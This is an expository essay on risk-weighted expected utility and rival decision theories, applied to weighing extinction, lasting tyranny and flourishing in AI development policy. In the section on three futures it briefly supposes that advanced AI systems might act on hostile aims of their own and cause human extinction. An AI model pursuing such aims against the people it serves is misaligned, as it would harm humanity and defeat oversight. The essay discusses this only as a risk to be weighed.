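# Risk-weighted expected utility and rational risk aversion about AI catastrophe

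## Expected utility and the sources of risk aversion

Expected utility theory, the standard rule in decision theory for choosing under uncertainty, ranks options by the average value of their possible results, weighted by probability. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some philosophers and economists have rejected this rule because a reasonable person may care more about how badly things could go than an average allows. The best-developed alternative of this kind is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Philosophers have since applied it to human extinction. The same issue arises for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which could lead to anything from an extraordinarily good future to the end of the species, with no second attempt to let good and bad luck even out.

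### Options, outcomes and averages

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The two options are taking it and leaving it. The walker can't control whether it rains, and puts the probability of rain at 0.6. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is. The three possible outcomes are staying dry but carrying an umbrella, with a utility of 5; getting wet, with a utility of 0; and staying dry with free hands, with a utility of 10.

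The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Taking the umbrella leads to the same outcome in any weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

A companion might reasonably decide otherwise. If the companion puts the chance of rain at 0.4, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 6 and beats taking it. (The two options tie at a probability of one half.) Or the companion may accept the forecast of 0.6 but mind the rain less, with utilities of 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Both walkers rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the better choice still differs because the gaps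 between their utilities differ. Utilities must therefore contain more information than a ranking. Their zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, but the relative size of the gaps is not.

These are the only two reasons the walkers can choose differently under expected utility theory. If they share all their probabilities and utilities, the theory requires them to make the same choice, except when two options tie for best and either is permissible.

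### The birdwatcher

Pettigrew (2022) challenges this result with a case in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, a paper about the view that securing a long and good future is among the most urgent priorities. Sheila is a keen birdwatcher who takes the same pleasure in each new species, however many she has already seen. She is choosing between two nature reserves for a birthday trip. At Shapwick Heath she is sure to see 49 new species. At Leighton Moss she thinks she is equally likely to see 100, if the migration has not started, or none, if it has.

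If each species is worth one unit of utility, Leighton Moss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 and Shapwick Heath has 49, so expected utility theory requires Sheila to choose Leighton Moss. Yet Pettigrew finds it quite rational for her to choose Shapwick Heath, giving up one species on average to rule out a birthday with no new birds. Pettigrew expects most people to go further and permit giving up 20 units of some good on average, by choosing 30 units for certain over an even chance of 100 or nothing, even when every unit is worth as much as the last.

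Risk aversion is a preference of this sort, for less spread-out prospects over more spread-out ones. Economists make "spread out" precise with the idea of a mean-preserving spread, a change that moves probability from the middle of a prospect towards both ends without changing the average. An even chance of 40 or 60 species is a mean-preserving spread of 50 species for certain, and an even chance of 0 or 100 is a wider one. Someone who is risk-averse about species dislikes each such change. Leighton Moss would be a mean-preserving spread of Shapwick Heath if its good case brought 98 species. Its good case brings two more than that, but Sheila may think two extra species too few to make up for the wider spread.

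Sheila, or anyone else who plays safe, might do so for any of three reasons, and we cannot tell which from the preference alone. The reasons have quite different consequences for a choice about AI.

### Each extra unit is worth less

The most familiar reason for caution is diminishing marginal utility, which means that each additional unit of a good adds less value than the one before. Daniel Bernoulli gave the classic illustration in 1738, a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thought that a rich man could sensibly buy it but a poor man could not, although the prizes and odds are the same for both.

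Suppose, for illustration, that the utility of a fortune is its square root. A man whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 95 if he keeps his money. If he buys the ticket, he will end with either 20,000 ducats or nothing, for an expected utility of about 71, so he should refuse. A man with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 if he refuses and an expected utility of roughly 1,000.5 if he buys, so he should buy. Both men maximise expected utility. The average prize of 10,000 ducats is more than the price, but for the poor man the utility of each extra ducat falls quickly as his fortune grows.

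Sheila cannot appeal to diminishing marginal utility, because the example is set up so that her hundredth species pleases her as much as her first. Under expected utility theory, an aversion to mean-preserving spreads in a good is the same thing as diminishing marginal utility in that good.

### The bad outcome counts for more

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, uses two coffee drinkers to show what the theory leaves out. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup, so a second has no value to them. The other enjoys several cups equally, but would need a very valuable upside before giving up a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two, but the second drinker declines the flip out of concern about ending up with none. An expected utility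 theorist has to describe both drinkers with a utility function that flattens out after the first cup, which seems false of the second drinker.

The economist Matthew Rabin identified a further difficulty in 2000. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If diminishing marginal utility fully explains this, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars. To justify refusing the small bet, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh with every $210 of additional wealth. This decline compounds, so the total value of any gain, however large, stays below a fixed limit, which is too low to make up for the lost $1,000. Many people would refuse the small bet but very few would refuse the large one, so diminishing marginal utility probably does not explain all of people's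 risk aversion.

Alternatively, Sheila may give the bad case more weight than the good case just because it is worse. She still agrees that the migration is as likely to have started as not, and that 100 species are worth slightly more than twice as much as 49. Buchak's theory represents Sheila's attitude to the bad case with a function, separate from the utilities, that turns probabilities into weights.

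One reply for a defender of expected utility is to describe the outcomes more fully. If Sheila would come home from Leighton Moss regretting the 49 species she passed up, then the bad outcome is "no birds, and regret" rather than just "no birds". That outcome has a utility below zero, so the averages may favour Shapwick Heath after all.

Another reply depends on what utility measures. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took it to be pleasure or happiness, but most contemporary decision theorists take it to measure preference, including preferences between gambles. On the strictest version of that view, a person's utilities are whatever numbers represent her choices as maximising expected utility. Sheila's choice of Shapwick Heath would then mean that 49 species are worth more than half as much to her as 100 (taking none as zero), and her report that each bird pleases her equally would be irrelevant.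 The example is persuasive only to someone who thinks that Sheila can know how much she values an outcome without looking at her choices between gambles.

In arguments about the fate of humanity, utility often has such an independent meaning. Pettigrew defines it as the total happiness in the history of the world minus the total suffering, so the billionth happy life adds as much as the first. Anyone who accepts this measure cannot use diminishing marginal utility to justify caution about the human future. They must either maximize expected utility or argue directly for giving bad outcomes extra weight.

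### The probabilities are unknown

Sheila might also play safe because she does not trust the figure of 50%. She may only be able to say that the chance of a late migration is between 30% and 70%. Leighton Moss is then worth between 30 and 70 species on average, while Shapwick Heath is worth 49 whatever that chance is. This gives her a reason to choose Shapwick Heath if she dislikes relying on odds she cannot estimate precisely. Decision theorists call this uncertainty ambiguity, and an aversion to it is independent of how a person weighs bad outcomes when the odds are known.

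In ordinary life these motives are mixed, and a family that insures its house may well have all of them. Pettigrew's example separates them. The constant pleasure per species rules out diminishing marginal utility, and the firm 50% rules out ambiguity, so if choosing Shapwick Heath is still rational, the extra weight on the bad outcome has to explain why. The motives can't be separated this way for AI, because expert estimates of the dangers differ widely, and a person who favours caution may be responding to the lack of good probabilities rather than to the badness of the worst result.

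### Three futures and two ways of building AI

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes the sort of AI that raises questions on this scale. He has in mind systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at once. Of the dangers he lists, the two that matter most here are that the systems might act on hostile aims of their own, and that a dictator or a company might use them to gain power over the whole world. He also thinks the odds of overcoming the dangers are good, and expects a "hugely better world" afterwards.

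Three outcomes cover most of what is at stake. Flourishing is a long future in which people are free and their lives go very well. Extinction is the end of the human species, whether AI systems cause it themselves or people cause it with the help of AI. Lasting tyranny is a future in which a small group holds power over everyone else indefinitely.

Tyrannies have so far ended, so the word "lasting" needs some defence. The main argument comes from *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Rulers have always needed other people to work, pay taxes and fight for them, and this has limited what they could do. If AI systems can do the work and the fighting, rulers will no longer need other people, who will lose much of their leverage. Whoever is in charge could then use the same systems to find and defeat opponents. This argument is about what could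 happen and has no historical case to support it. 80,000 Hours also lists forces that could prevent this outcome, such as commercial competition that gives many different groups access to strong AI.

The division into three is crude. It omits futures in which AI systems rule over surviving humans, as well as the many middling futures that Pettigrew considers by far the most likely. Lasting tyranny also ranges from a future in which people are comfortable but have no say in anything to the worst case in Pettigrew's model, a billion years in which most people live in unremitting pain, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. Most people would rank the comfortable version above extinction, and many would rank Pettigrew's version below it.

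Policy can affect the chances of these futures partly by changing the number of independent developers. Development is concentrated when one project or very few, under one centre of control, build the most advanced AI, and diffuse when many independent projects build it and no single centre controls them. Arrangements in between are also possible. The Effective Altruism Forum post *ai centralization and the one ring* raises the possibility of a single project that trains the strongest models and licenses many companies to adapt and sell them. It also warns that a handful of separate projects might collude, and would together still hold a great deal of power.

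*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers whether to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Rival projects have a reason to hurry and neglect safety. A merger would end the rivalry between Western projects, but it might drive China to move faster. A merger would also remove the competitors who could expose or check an abuse of power, which makes a permanent dictatorship more likely. Forethought finds the balance very unclear and leans tentatively against a single project. The paper considers merging only Western projects, so a second centre of power could remain in China.

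### Agreement on the facts and the values

Suppose two ministers agree on how likely extinction and lasting tyranny would be with one project and with many. They also agree on how good or bad each future would be, including how much better one is than another. If expected utility theory is correct, they have no reason left to disagree about which policy to choose. One policy has the higher expected utility, and a minister who opposes it has made a mistake.

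Pettigrew describes eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of a snow-covered mountain, where one fall would badly injure them all. They want the summit equally, dread injury equally, and place the same intermediate value on going down safely. On Buchak's theory, they can also agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do, and in this case five would climb on while three would turn back. They differ over how much weight the bad case should have, and none of them has miscalculated.

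Two people who agree on every probability and every value could still rationally disagree about AI policy if it is rational to give bad outcomes extra weight, and if that weight is enough to reverse the expected-utility ranking of the policies. Which policy the extra weight favours depends on which outcome is ranked worst. If ministers rank extinction lowest, it favours whichever policy makes extinction less likely. If they rank lasting tyranny lowest, the same risk aversion can favour the opposite policy.

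## Risk-weighted expected utility and its rivals

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) makes one change to expected utility, and the change is easiest to see after rewriting the average in a less familiar form. Buchak's example is a day at the beach. The weather will be cold with probability 0.2, warm with probability 0.4 or hot with probability 0.4, and the day will have a utility of 2, 3 or 6 accordingly. Its expected utility is

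0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.

We can reach the same total by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement on it. Anyone who goes to the beach is certain to get at least 2. With probability 0.8 the weather is warm or hot, and they get at least 1 more. With probability 0.4 it is hot, and they get another 3 on top. This gives

2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

Written this way, expected utility theory multiplies the size of each improvement by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak thinks that a rational person need not keep to this exact proportion. Someone who cares most about how the day goes in poor weather may give less weight to improvements that arrive only in good weather. In REU a risk function, r, turns each probability into a weight. If r(p) = p², the probability of 0.8 becomes a weight of 0.64, and 0.4 becomes 0.16. The day is then worth

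2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

For any option, let u₁ be the utility of its worst outcome and uₙ that of its best, with the others in order between them, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. Then

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

If r(p) = p, this is just expected utility.

The formula also implies a weight for each whole outcome, which is the weight of doing at least that well minus the weight of doing better. At the beach these weights are 0.36 for cold weather, 0.48 for warm and 0.16 for hot. Warm and hot weather are equally likely, but warm weather has three times the weight because it ranks lower, which is why economists call this family of rules rank-dependent utility.

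### The risk function

Every risk function must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, so an impossible improvement has no weight and a certain one has full weight. The function must also never fall as the probability rises. Together, these conditions keep an option's value between the values of its worst and best outcomes. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, requires only these conditions, while Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, gives a stricter version in which r is continuous and strictly increasing. Continuity prevents a tiny change in probability from causing a jump in value. If r is strictly increasing, every possible improvement has some weight, however unlikely it is. REU then respects stochastic dominance: one option has a higher REU than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance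 of reaching some level.

Within these limits, the agent can choose the shape of r. If r is convex, such as p², the weight on an improvement falls proportionally faster than its probability, and the agent is risk-avoidant. If r is concave, such as the square root of p, the agent is risk-inclined. Buchak compares a stable but dull job, with a utility of 4, to work at a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected utility maximiser would narrowly prefer it to the stable job. Its risk-weighted expected utility is 3.10 for someone with r(p) = p², who should take the stable job, and 4.88 for someone whose risk function is the square root.

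Sheila, the birdwatcher from the previous section, needs to be only slightly risk-averse to prefer 49 species for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. If her risk function is r(p) = pᵏ, any exponent above about 1.03 is enough. Pettigrew expects most people to permit preferring 30 units for certain to an even chance of 100 or nothing, which requires an exponent above about 1.74.

A convex risk function also avoids the problem that Rabin found with small bets. Suppose someone values every dollar equally and their risk function has an exponent of 1.09, which gives an even chance a weight of about 0.47. They would refuse to risk $100 for an equal chance of gaining $110, because the $210 difference between the outcomes, multiplied by 0.47, is only $98.70. But they would risk $1,000 for an equal chance of gaining $1,200, because 0.47 times the $2,200 difference is $1,034.

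The exponent k matters most for unlikely catastrophes. If the worst outcome has a probability of 1%, its weight is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 1.99% for k = 2 and 2.97% for k = 3. The weight of a rare disaster is therefore roughly k times its probability. An agent with k = 2 gives such a disaster about twice the weight that an expected utility maximiser does, but gives a best outcome with a probability of 1% a weight of only 0.01%.

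### The worst of several draws

When k is a whole number, the REU of a gamble is the expected utility of the worst of k independent tries at it. For k = 2, this means the worse of two independent beach days with the same forecast. The worse day has a utility of at least 3 only if neither day is cold, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It has a utility of 6 only if both are hot, which has a probability of 0.16. The expected utility of the worse day is therefore 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12, which equals the REU of a single day with r(p) = p².

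The same holds for any whole number k. If one draw reaches some level of utility with probability p, then k independent draws all reach it with probability pᵏ. REU with r(p) = pᵏ therefore equals the expected utility of the worst of k draws. Eeckhoudt, Laeven and Schlesinger (2017), in *Risk Apportionment*, give this derivation for amounts of money, and it also works for utilities. The value of the day at the beach falls from 4 to 3.12 with two draws, 2.70 with three and 2.11 with ten, and it approaches the worst case of 2 as k grows.

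The beachgoer gets only one day, but imagining extra draws helps us judge how cautious a given exponent is. Someone with k = 2 values a single, unrepeatable event as if it would happen twice and only the worse result would count, which does not seem wildly pessimistic. Someone with k = 100 values it as if it would happen a hundred times and only the worst result would count.

### The Allais paradox

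In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that remains the best-known evidence for theories like REU. In the first, a person can take either $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, the person can take either an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites studies that found these preferences in economic and healthcare choices.

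No utilities can make sense of both answers under expected utility theory. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring the certain million means that

u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, and so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million means that

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two results contradict each other.

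REU allows both answers. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, the certain million is worth 1. The alternative gamble gives at least $1 million with probability 0.99 and $5 million with probability 0.10, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. In the second choice, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

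The source of the difference is easier to see if we treat the choices as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, much as Ahmed does in the review *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
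| Second choice, risky | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes, so an expected utility maximiser can ignore them. The statistician Leonard Savage made ignoring such shared outcomes a requirement of rationality, known as the sure-thing principle. The two choices are identical on the first 11 tickets, so anyone who follows the principle must play safe in both or take the risk in both.

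Under REU, the importance of ticket 1 depends on the other tickets. In the first choice, taking the risk lowers the chance of at least $1 million from 100% to 99%. The weight on that million falls from 1 to 0.9801, a loss of 0.0199. In the second choice, the chance drops from 11% to 10%, and the weight falls from 0.0121 to 0.01, a loss of 0.0021. The possibility of $5 million instead of $1 million adds 0.01 in both cases, which is too little to make up for the loss in the first choice but more than enough in the second.

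The exponent needed to produce the usual pair of answers depends on the utilities. Someone who values every dollar equally would give $5 million a utility of 5. They would take the risk in both choices with k = 2, but give the usual answers with k = 3.

The paradox does not prove that expected utility theory is wrong. *Risk and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists three ways to respond: reject the theory, as Buchak does; judge the common preferences irrational; or redescribe the outcomes, for example by counting regret as part of the outcome when ticket 1 pays nothing.

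### From Quiggin to Buchak

Economists had been trying for decades to explain such choices with functions that distort probabilities. The simplest approach distorts the probability of each outcome separately, but it can absurdly lead a person to turn down an option that cannot leave them worse off and might leave them better off. Suppose a person squares every probability. They would value a guaranteed utility of 1 at 1, but an even chance of 1 or 1.01 at only 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.01 = 0.5025.

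In 1982 the economist John Quiggin solved this problem with his theory of anticipated utility, which distorts cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of getting at least a certain amount. The even chance of 1 or 1.01 is then worth 1 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 1.0025, a little more than a certain 1. Other economists built on the same idea, including Menahem Yaari, whose 1987 dual theory treats every dollar as equally valuable, so that all aversion to risk comes from the weights.

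Easwaran points out that REU has the same formula as Quiggin's anticipated utility. Quiggin's theory takes probabilities as given, as they are in a lottery. One of Buchak's additions was subjective probability, a person's own degrees of belief about events. A theory about AI catastrophe needs this because no one is given the odds of extinction.

Buchak also argues that such preferences are rational, whereas Quiggin set out to describe how people choose. In her view, a person choosing a means to their ends must consider how valuable and how likely each possible result is, and must also decide how far a better result in some circumstances makes up for a worse result in others. Under expected utility theory, this trade-off is the same for everyone, but Buchak thinks people may set it for themselves. Critics object that the resulting preferences are inconsistent over time.

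Buchak also proved a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if they were maximising REU. These conditions are strictly weaker than those behind expected utility theory, so every expected utility maximiser meets them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main change is to replace the sure-thing principle with a restricted version, which applies only when the options rank the possible circumstances in the same order. The Allais options rank them differently, because ticket 1 pays less than tickets 12 to 100 in the risky option of the first choice and more in the safe option of the second. People who dispute REU can therefore argue about whether reason requires the full principle or only the restricted one, without deciding whether utilities and risk functions are real features of the mind.

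### Maximin, weighted-linear utility and prospect theory

Several other rules also give extra weight to bad outcomes, and a single case can separate them. Suppose an agent can have a utility of 1 for certain, or a coin flip between 0 and 4. A third possibility is to let another coin decide which of these two to take, which produces a 25% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 1 and a 25% chance of 4. Each rule values the three options differently:

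| Rule | Certain 1 | Flip between 0 and 4 | Let a coin decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| REU, r(p) = p² | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Maximin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted-linear utility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prospect theory, starting from 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Prospect theory, starting from 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Maximin ranks options only by their worst possible outcome, so it puts the certain 1 first and ranks the other two equally. It corresponds to a risk function that is 0 for every probability below 1, and REU approaches it as k grows. Because that function is flat below 1, maximin violates stochastic dominance. For example, it ranks a coin flip for 0 or 4 equally with a coin flip for 0 or 1,000. If extinction is the worst outcome, a policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of it is no better under maximin than a policy that makes it almost certain. Easwaran shows how to avoid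 this defect while still prioritizing the worst case, by giving the worst outcome infinite weight and all others some positive weight. An agent following such a rule compares worst cases first and uses the other outcomes to break ties.

The REU agent in the table values the first two options equally, yet thinks it worse to let a coin decide between them. The coin halves the chance of getting 4, from 50% to 25%, but cuts the weight of that chance to a quarter, from 0.25 to 0.0625. This preference violates a condition called Betweenness, which requires a person who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent between either one and a random choice between them. Bottomley and Williamson defend Betweenness as a requirement of rationality in *Rational risk-aversion* (2024), and propose weighted-linear utility as a theory that respects it.

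In weighted-linear utility, an outcome's weight depends on how good it is and not on its rank. The rule multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight, w, that is smaller for better outcomes, and then takes the average:

WLU = (p₁w₁u₁ + … + pₙwₙuₙ) ÷ (p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ).

The table uses w = 2/(2 + u), which gives a utility of 0 a weight of 1 and a utility of 4 a weight of 1/3. The coin flip between 0 and 4 is then worth 1, the same as the certain option, and so is any random choice between the flip and the certain option.

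Weighted-linear utility also allows people to be more cautious when the stakes are higher. Suppose that a person has $10,000 and values each dollar equally. Under REU with r(p) = p², an even chance of gaining or losing $100 is as bad as losing $50 for certain, and an even chance of doubling their money or losing it all is as bad as losing $5,000, which is half the stake in both cases. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that Bottomley and Williamson's working example gives a sum of x dollars a weight of 1/(1 + x^(1/4)). With that weight, the small gamble is as bad as losing about 23 cents, and the large one is as bad as losing about $8,560. If this theory is right, the caution that people show about ordinary bets may be a poor guide to how cautious they should be about the future of humanity.

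Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current position, and losses matter more to them than gains of the same size. The table assumes that losses count four times as much as gains and that probabilities are not distorted. A person who starts with nothing sees only gains, and prefers a coin flip for 0 or 4 to a sure 1. A person who already has the 1 sees the same flip as a chance of losing 1 or gaining 3, and refuses it. The final outcomes are identical, so REU and weighted-linear utility rank the options the same way for both people.

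Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 version of prospect theory adopted rank-dependent weights. Eeckhoudt and colleagues note that its weighting function usually has an inverse S shape when researchers fit it to experiments, meaning that people overweight unlikely outcomes that are very good or very bad. Someone with these weights might buy both lottery tickets and insurance. REU permits this pattern, since a risk function need not be convex everywhere, but such a person would give extra weight to a small chance of a wonderful future as well as to a small chance of catastrophe.

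### Telling beliefs, values and caution apart

Three hypothetical officials, Ada, Ben and Cara, each refuse to license an AI system. They all assign a utility of 100 to the good result they hope the system will bring, and 85 to the result of refusing.

- Ada thinks that the chance of a disaster is 20%, and gives a disaster a utility of 0. Licensing the system has an expected utility of 80.
- Ben puts the chance at 10%, but thinks a disaster would be far worse, with a utility of −100. Licensing has an expected utility of 80.
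- Cara puts the chance at 10% and gives a disaster a utility of 0, like Ada, but has the risk function r(p) = p². Licensing has an REU of 0.9² × 100 = 81.

An observer who sees only the refusals cannot tell which probabilities, utilities and risk function led to them. A single choice shows which option ranks higher, and many combinations of the three produce the same ranking.

A second choice can distinguish Cara from Ada and Ben. Suppose the officials must decide before someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the good result of 100 follows whatever they decided, and if it lands tails, their decision takes effect. Ada and Ben must still refuse, because heads adds the same amount to both options, making refusing worth 92.5 and licensing 90 for each of them. For Cara, refusing is worth 85 + 0.5² × 15 = 88.75, while licensing now has only a 5% chance of disaster and is worth 0.95² × 100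 = 90.25, so she grants the licence. The Allais choices work in the same way. Someone who plays safe in the first and takes the risk in the second cannot be maximising expected utility if they accept the stated odds and care only about the money.

The observer can tell Ada and Ben apart by offering a prize and asking each whether they would rather bet on a disaster or on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 15 of the 100 balls are red. Ada will bet on the disaster and Ben on the ball. Because the prize is the same either way and a higher probability always has a higher weight, each official's choice depends only on their probabilities, not on their utilities or risk function. This assumes that the prize would be worth as much after a disaster as without one, and that neither official minds betting on unknown odds.

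An observer can also measure a person's utilities without knowing their risk function. Suppose a coin flip pays $10 on heads and $100 on tails, and the person says tails must pay $10 more to make up for cutting the heads payment to $5. The observer then asks the same question about a flip that pays $10 on heads and $110 on tails. If the answer is $10 again, the step from $100 to $110 is worth as much to the person as the step from $110 to $120, because both steps make up for the same cut and the weights are the same. If the answer is $15, extra dollars are worth less to the person as the payment grows. Once the observer has the utilities, they can work out the risk function from simpler gambles. Someone who values an even chance of 0 or 100 units of utility the same as a certain 25 has r(0.5) = 0.25.

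Common tests of risk aversion do not separate these causes. In a well-known 2002 experiment, Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people ten choices between a safer gamble, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who maximises the average payment picks the safer gamble four times and then switches. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that, across the conditions, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse. But an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the money would pick the safer gamble six times, and so would someone who values every cent equally and has r(p) = p².

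Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on hypothetical gambles to measure attitudes to risk, because the results vary between methods and often fail to predict what people do. Extinction poses a further problem, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. To find out why someone fears it, researchers must rely heavily on what that person says about how likely and how bad it would be, and on how they choose in less serious cases.

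## Whether giving extra weight to the worst outcomes is rational

People often give bad outcomes extra weight, but this could be a mistake, like misjudging odds. Buchak argues that the extra weight can be a reasonable way to pursue one's goals. Critics reply that it makes people contradict themselves and turn down free information, or that it makes almost no difference over a lifetime of choices.

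### Buchak's positive case

Decision theory is mostly about instrumental rationality, or taking effective means to one's ends, whatever they are. It requires a person's preferences and beliefs to be consistent. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that someone can meet these demands and still not know what to do, because she hasn't decided how much a secure minimum matters compared with the chance of something excellent. Expected utility theory decides this for her by treating a loss in one case as worth accepting for any larger gain in an equally likely case. Buchak thinks that taking effective means to one's ends doesn't require this particular tradeoff.

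In risk-weighted expected utility (REU) theory, a person can give bad outcomes extra weight without believing they are more likely. A pessimist might think that rain becomes more likely once he has planned a picnic. REU rules this out because it requires people always to prefer attaching the better of two prizes to the more likely of two events, so their probabilities stay the same whichever event carries the better prize.

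If the argument works, it shows that giving extra weight to the worst outcomes is rationally permissible, but not that it is required. A minister who gives equally likely good and bad cases equal weight is no less rational than one with k = 2, and the same is true of a minister who gives extra weight to the best outcomes. REU can therefore defend a cautious AI policy against the charge of irrationality, but it cannot show that a less cautious minister has made a mistake.

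Pettigrew now argues that consequentialists should choose by a risk-sensitive theory, but he earlier defended expected utility with an argument about accuracy. Buchak illustrates that argument in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* with two bets on a coin. One pays 100 units of utility on heads, the other pays 100 on tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. An expected utility maximiser values each bet at 50, while someone with the risk function r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second, so the second person's valuations are certain to be further from the truth overall.

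Buchak replies that the value of an option reflects how it ranks as a means to one's ends, not a forecast of its result, and that someone who cares most about bad cases has no reason to count every error equally. But she accepts as a drawback of the theory that REU maximisers cannot think of themselves as simply trying to estimate accurately what each option is worth.

### The sure-thing principle

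Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before an election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it without knowing who will win. More exactly, if two options have the same result in some event, a person's preference between them should not depend on what that result is. Under independence, the version for lotteries with known odds, anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B if the other 90% is the same in both.

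The principle is attractive because only one event will happen. In the Allais lottery, the winning ticket is either one of the first 11 or one of the other 89. If it is one of the 89, the choice makes no difference. If it is one of the 11, what the other 89 would have paid hardly seems to matter, yet under REU that amount can determine the choice.

Buchak agrees that the losing tickets do not change how good a million dollars is. But before the draw, a person chooses between whole options, and a whole option has features that none of its parts has, such as a worst case. The safe option guarantees $1 million only because all hundred tickets pay it. If 89 of them pay nothing, the worst case is getting nothing, regardless of what ticket 1 pays.

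In another of Buchak's examples, a woman values every dollar equally but gives the worse side of a coin two-thirds of the weight (k ≈ 1.58). If heads pays $10 and tails pays $50, she is indifferent to giving up the $10 on heads for another $20 on tails. If heads pays $110 and tails pays $50, she is eager to make the same exchange, because it now moves money from the better side to the worse. Buchak compares this to redistribution. We might think it fair to take $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but not the other way round.

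A critic can answer that the rich and the poor both exist, while only one side of the coin will come up. On this view, a bad possibility that never happens is no reason to give less weight to a good one that does. Buchak responds that this assumes the value of an option is just the sum of the values of its parts, which is the point in dispute. I do not think either side has a premise that the other must accept.

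Researchers have tested whether people stand by the Allais answers after reading the arguments. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) describes experiments from 1968 in which Kenneth MacCrimmon showed participants a written case for each pair of answers and asked which was more logical. Only about 40% had given the Allais answers, but 80% preferred the reasoning for them in one experiment and 50% did in another. In a 2003 study of health outcomes by Adam Oliver, 14 of 38 people gave Allais-type answers. Seven of these 14 explained both choices; two gave reasons that fit REU, two gave reasons closer to loss aversion, and three gave a mixture. Some people seem to reason as Buchak describes, but the samples are small, and the popularity of an argument doesn't show that it is sound.

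### Outcomes that are themselves uncertain

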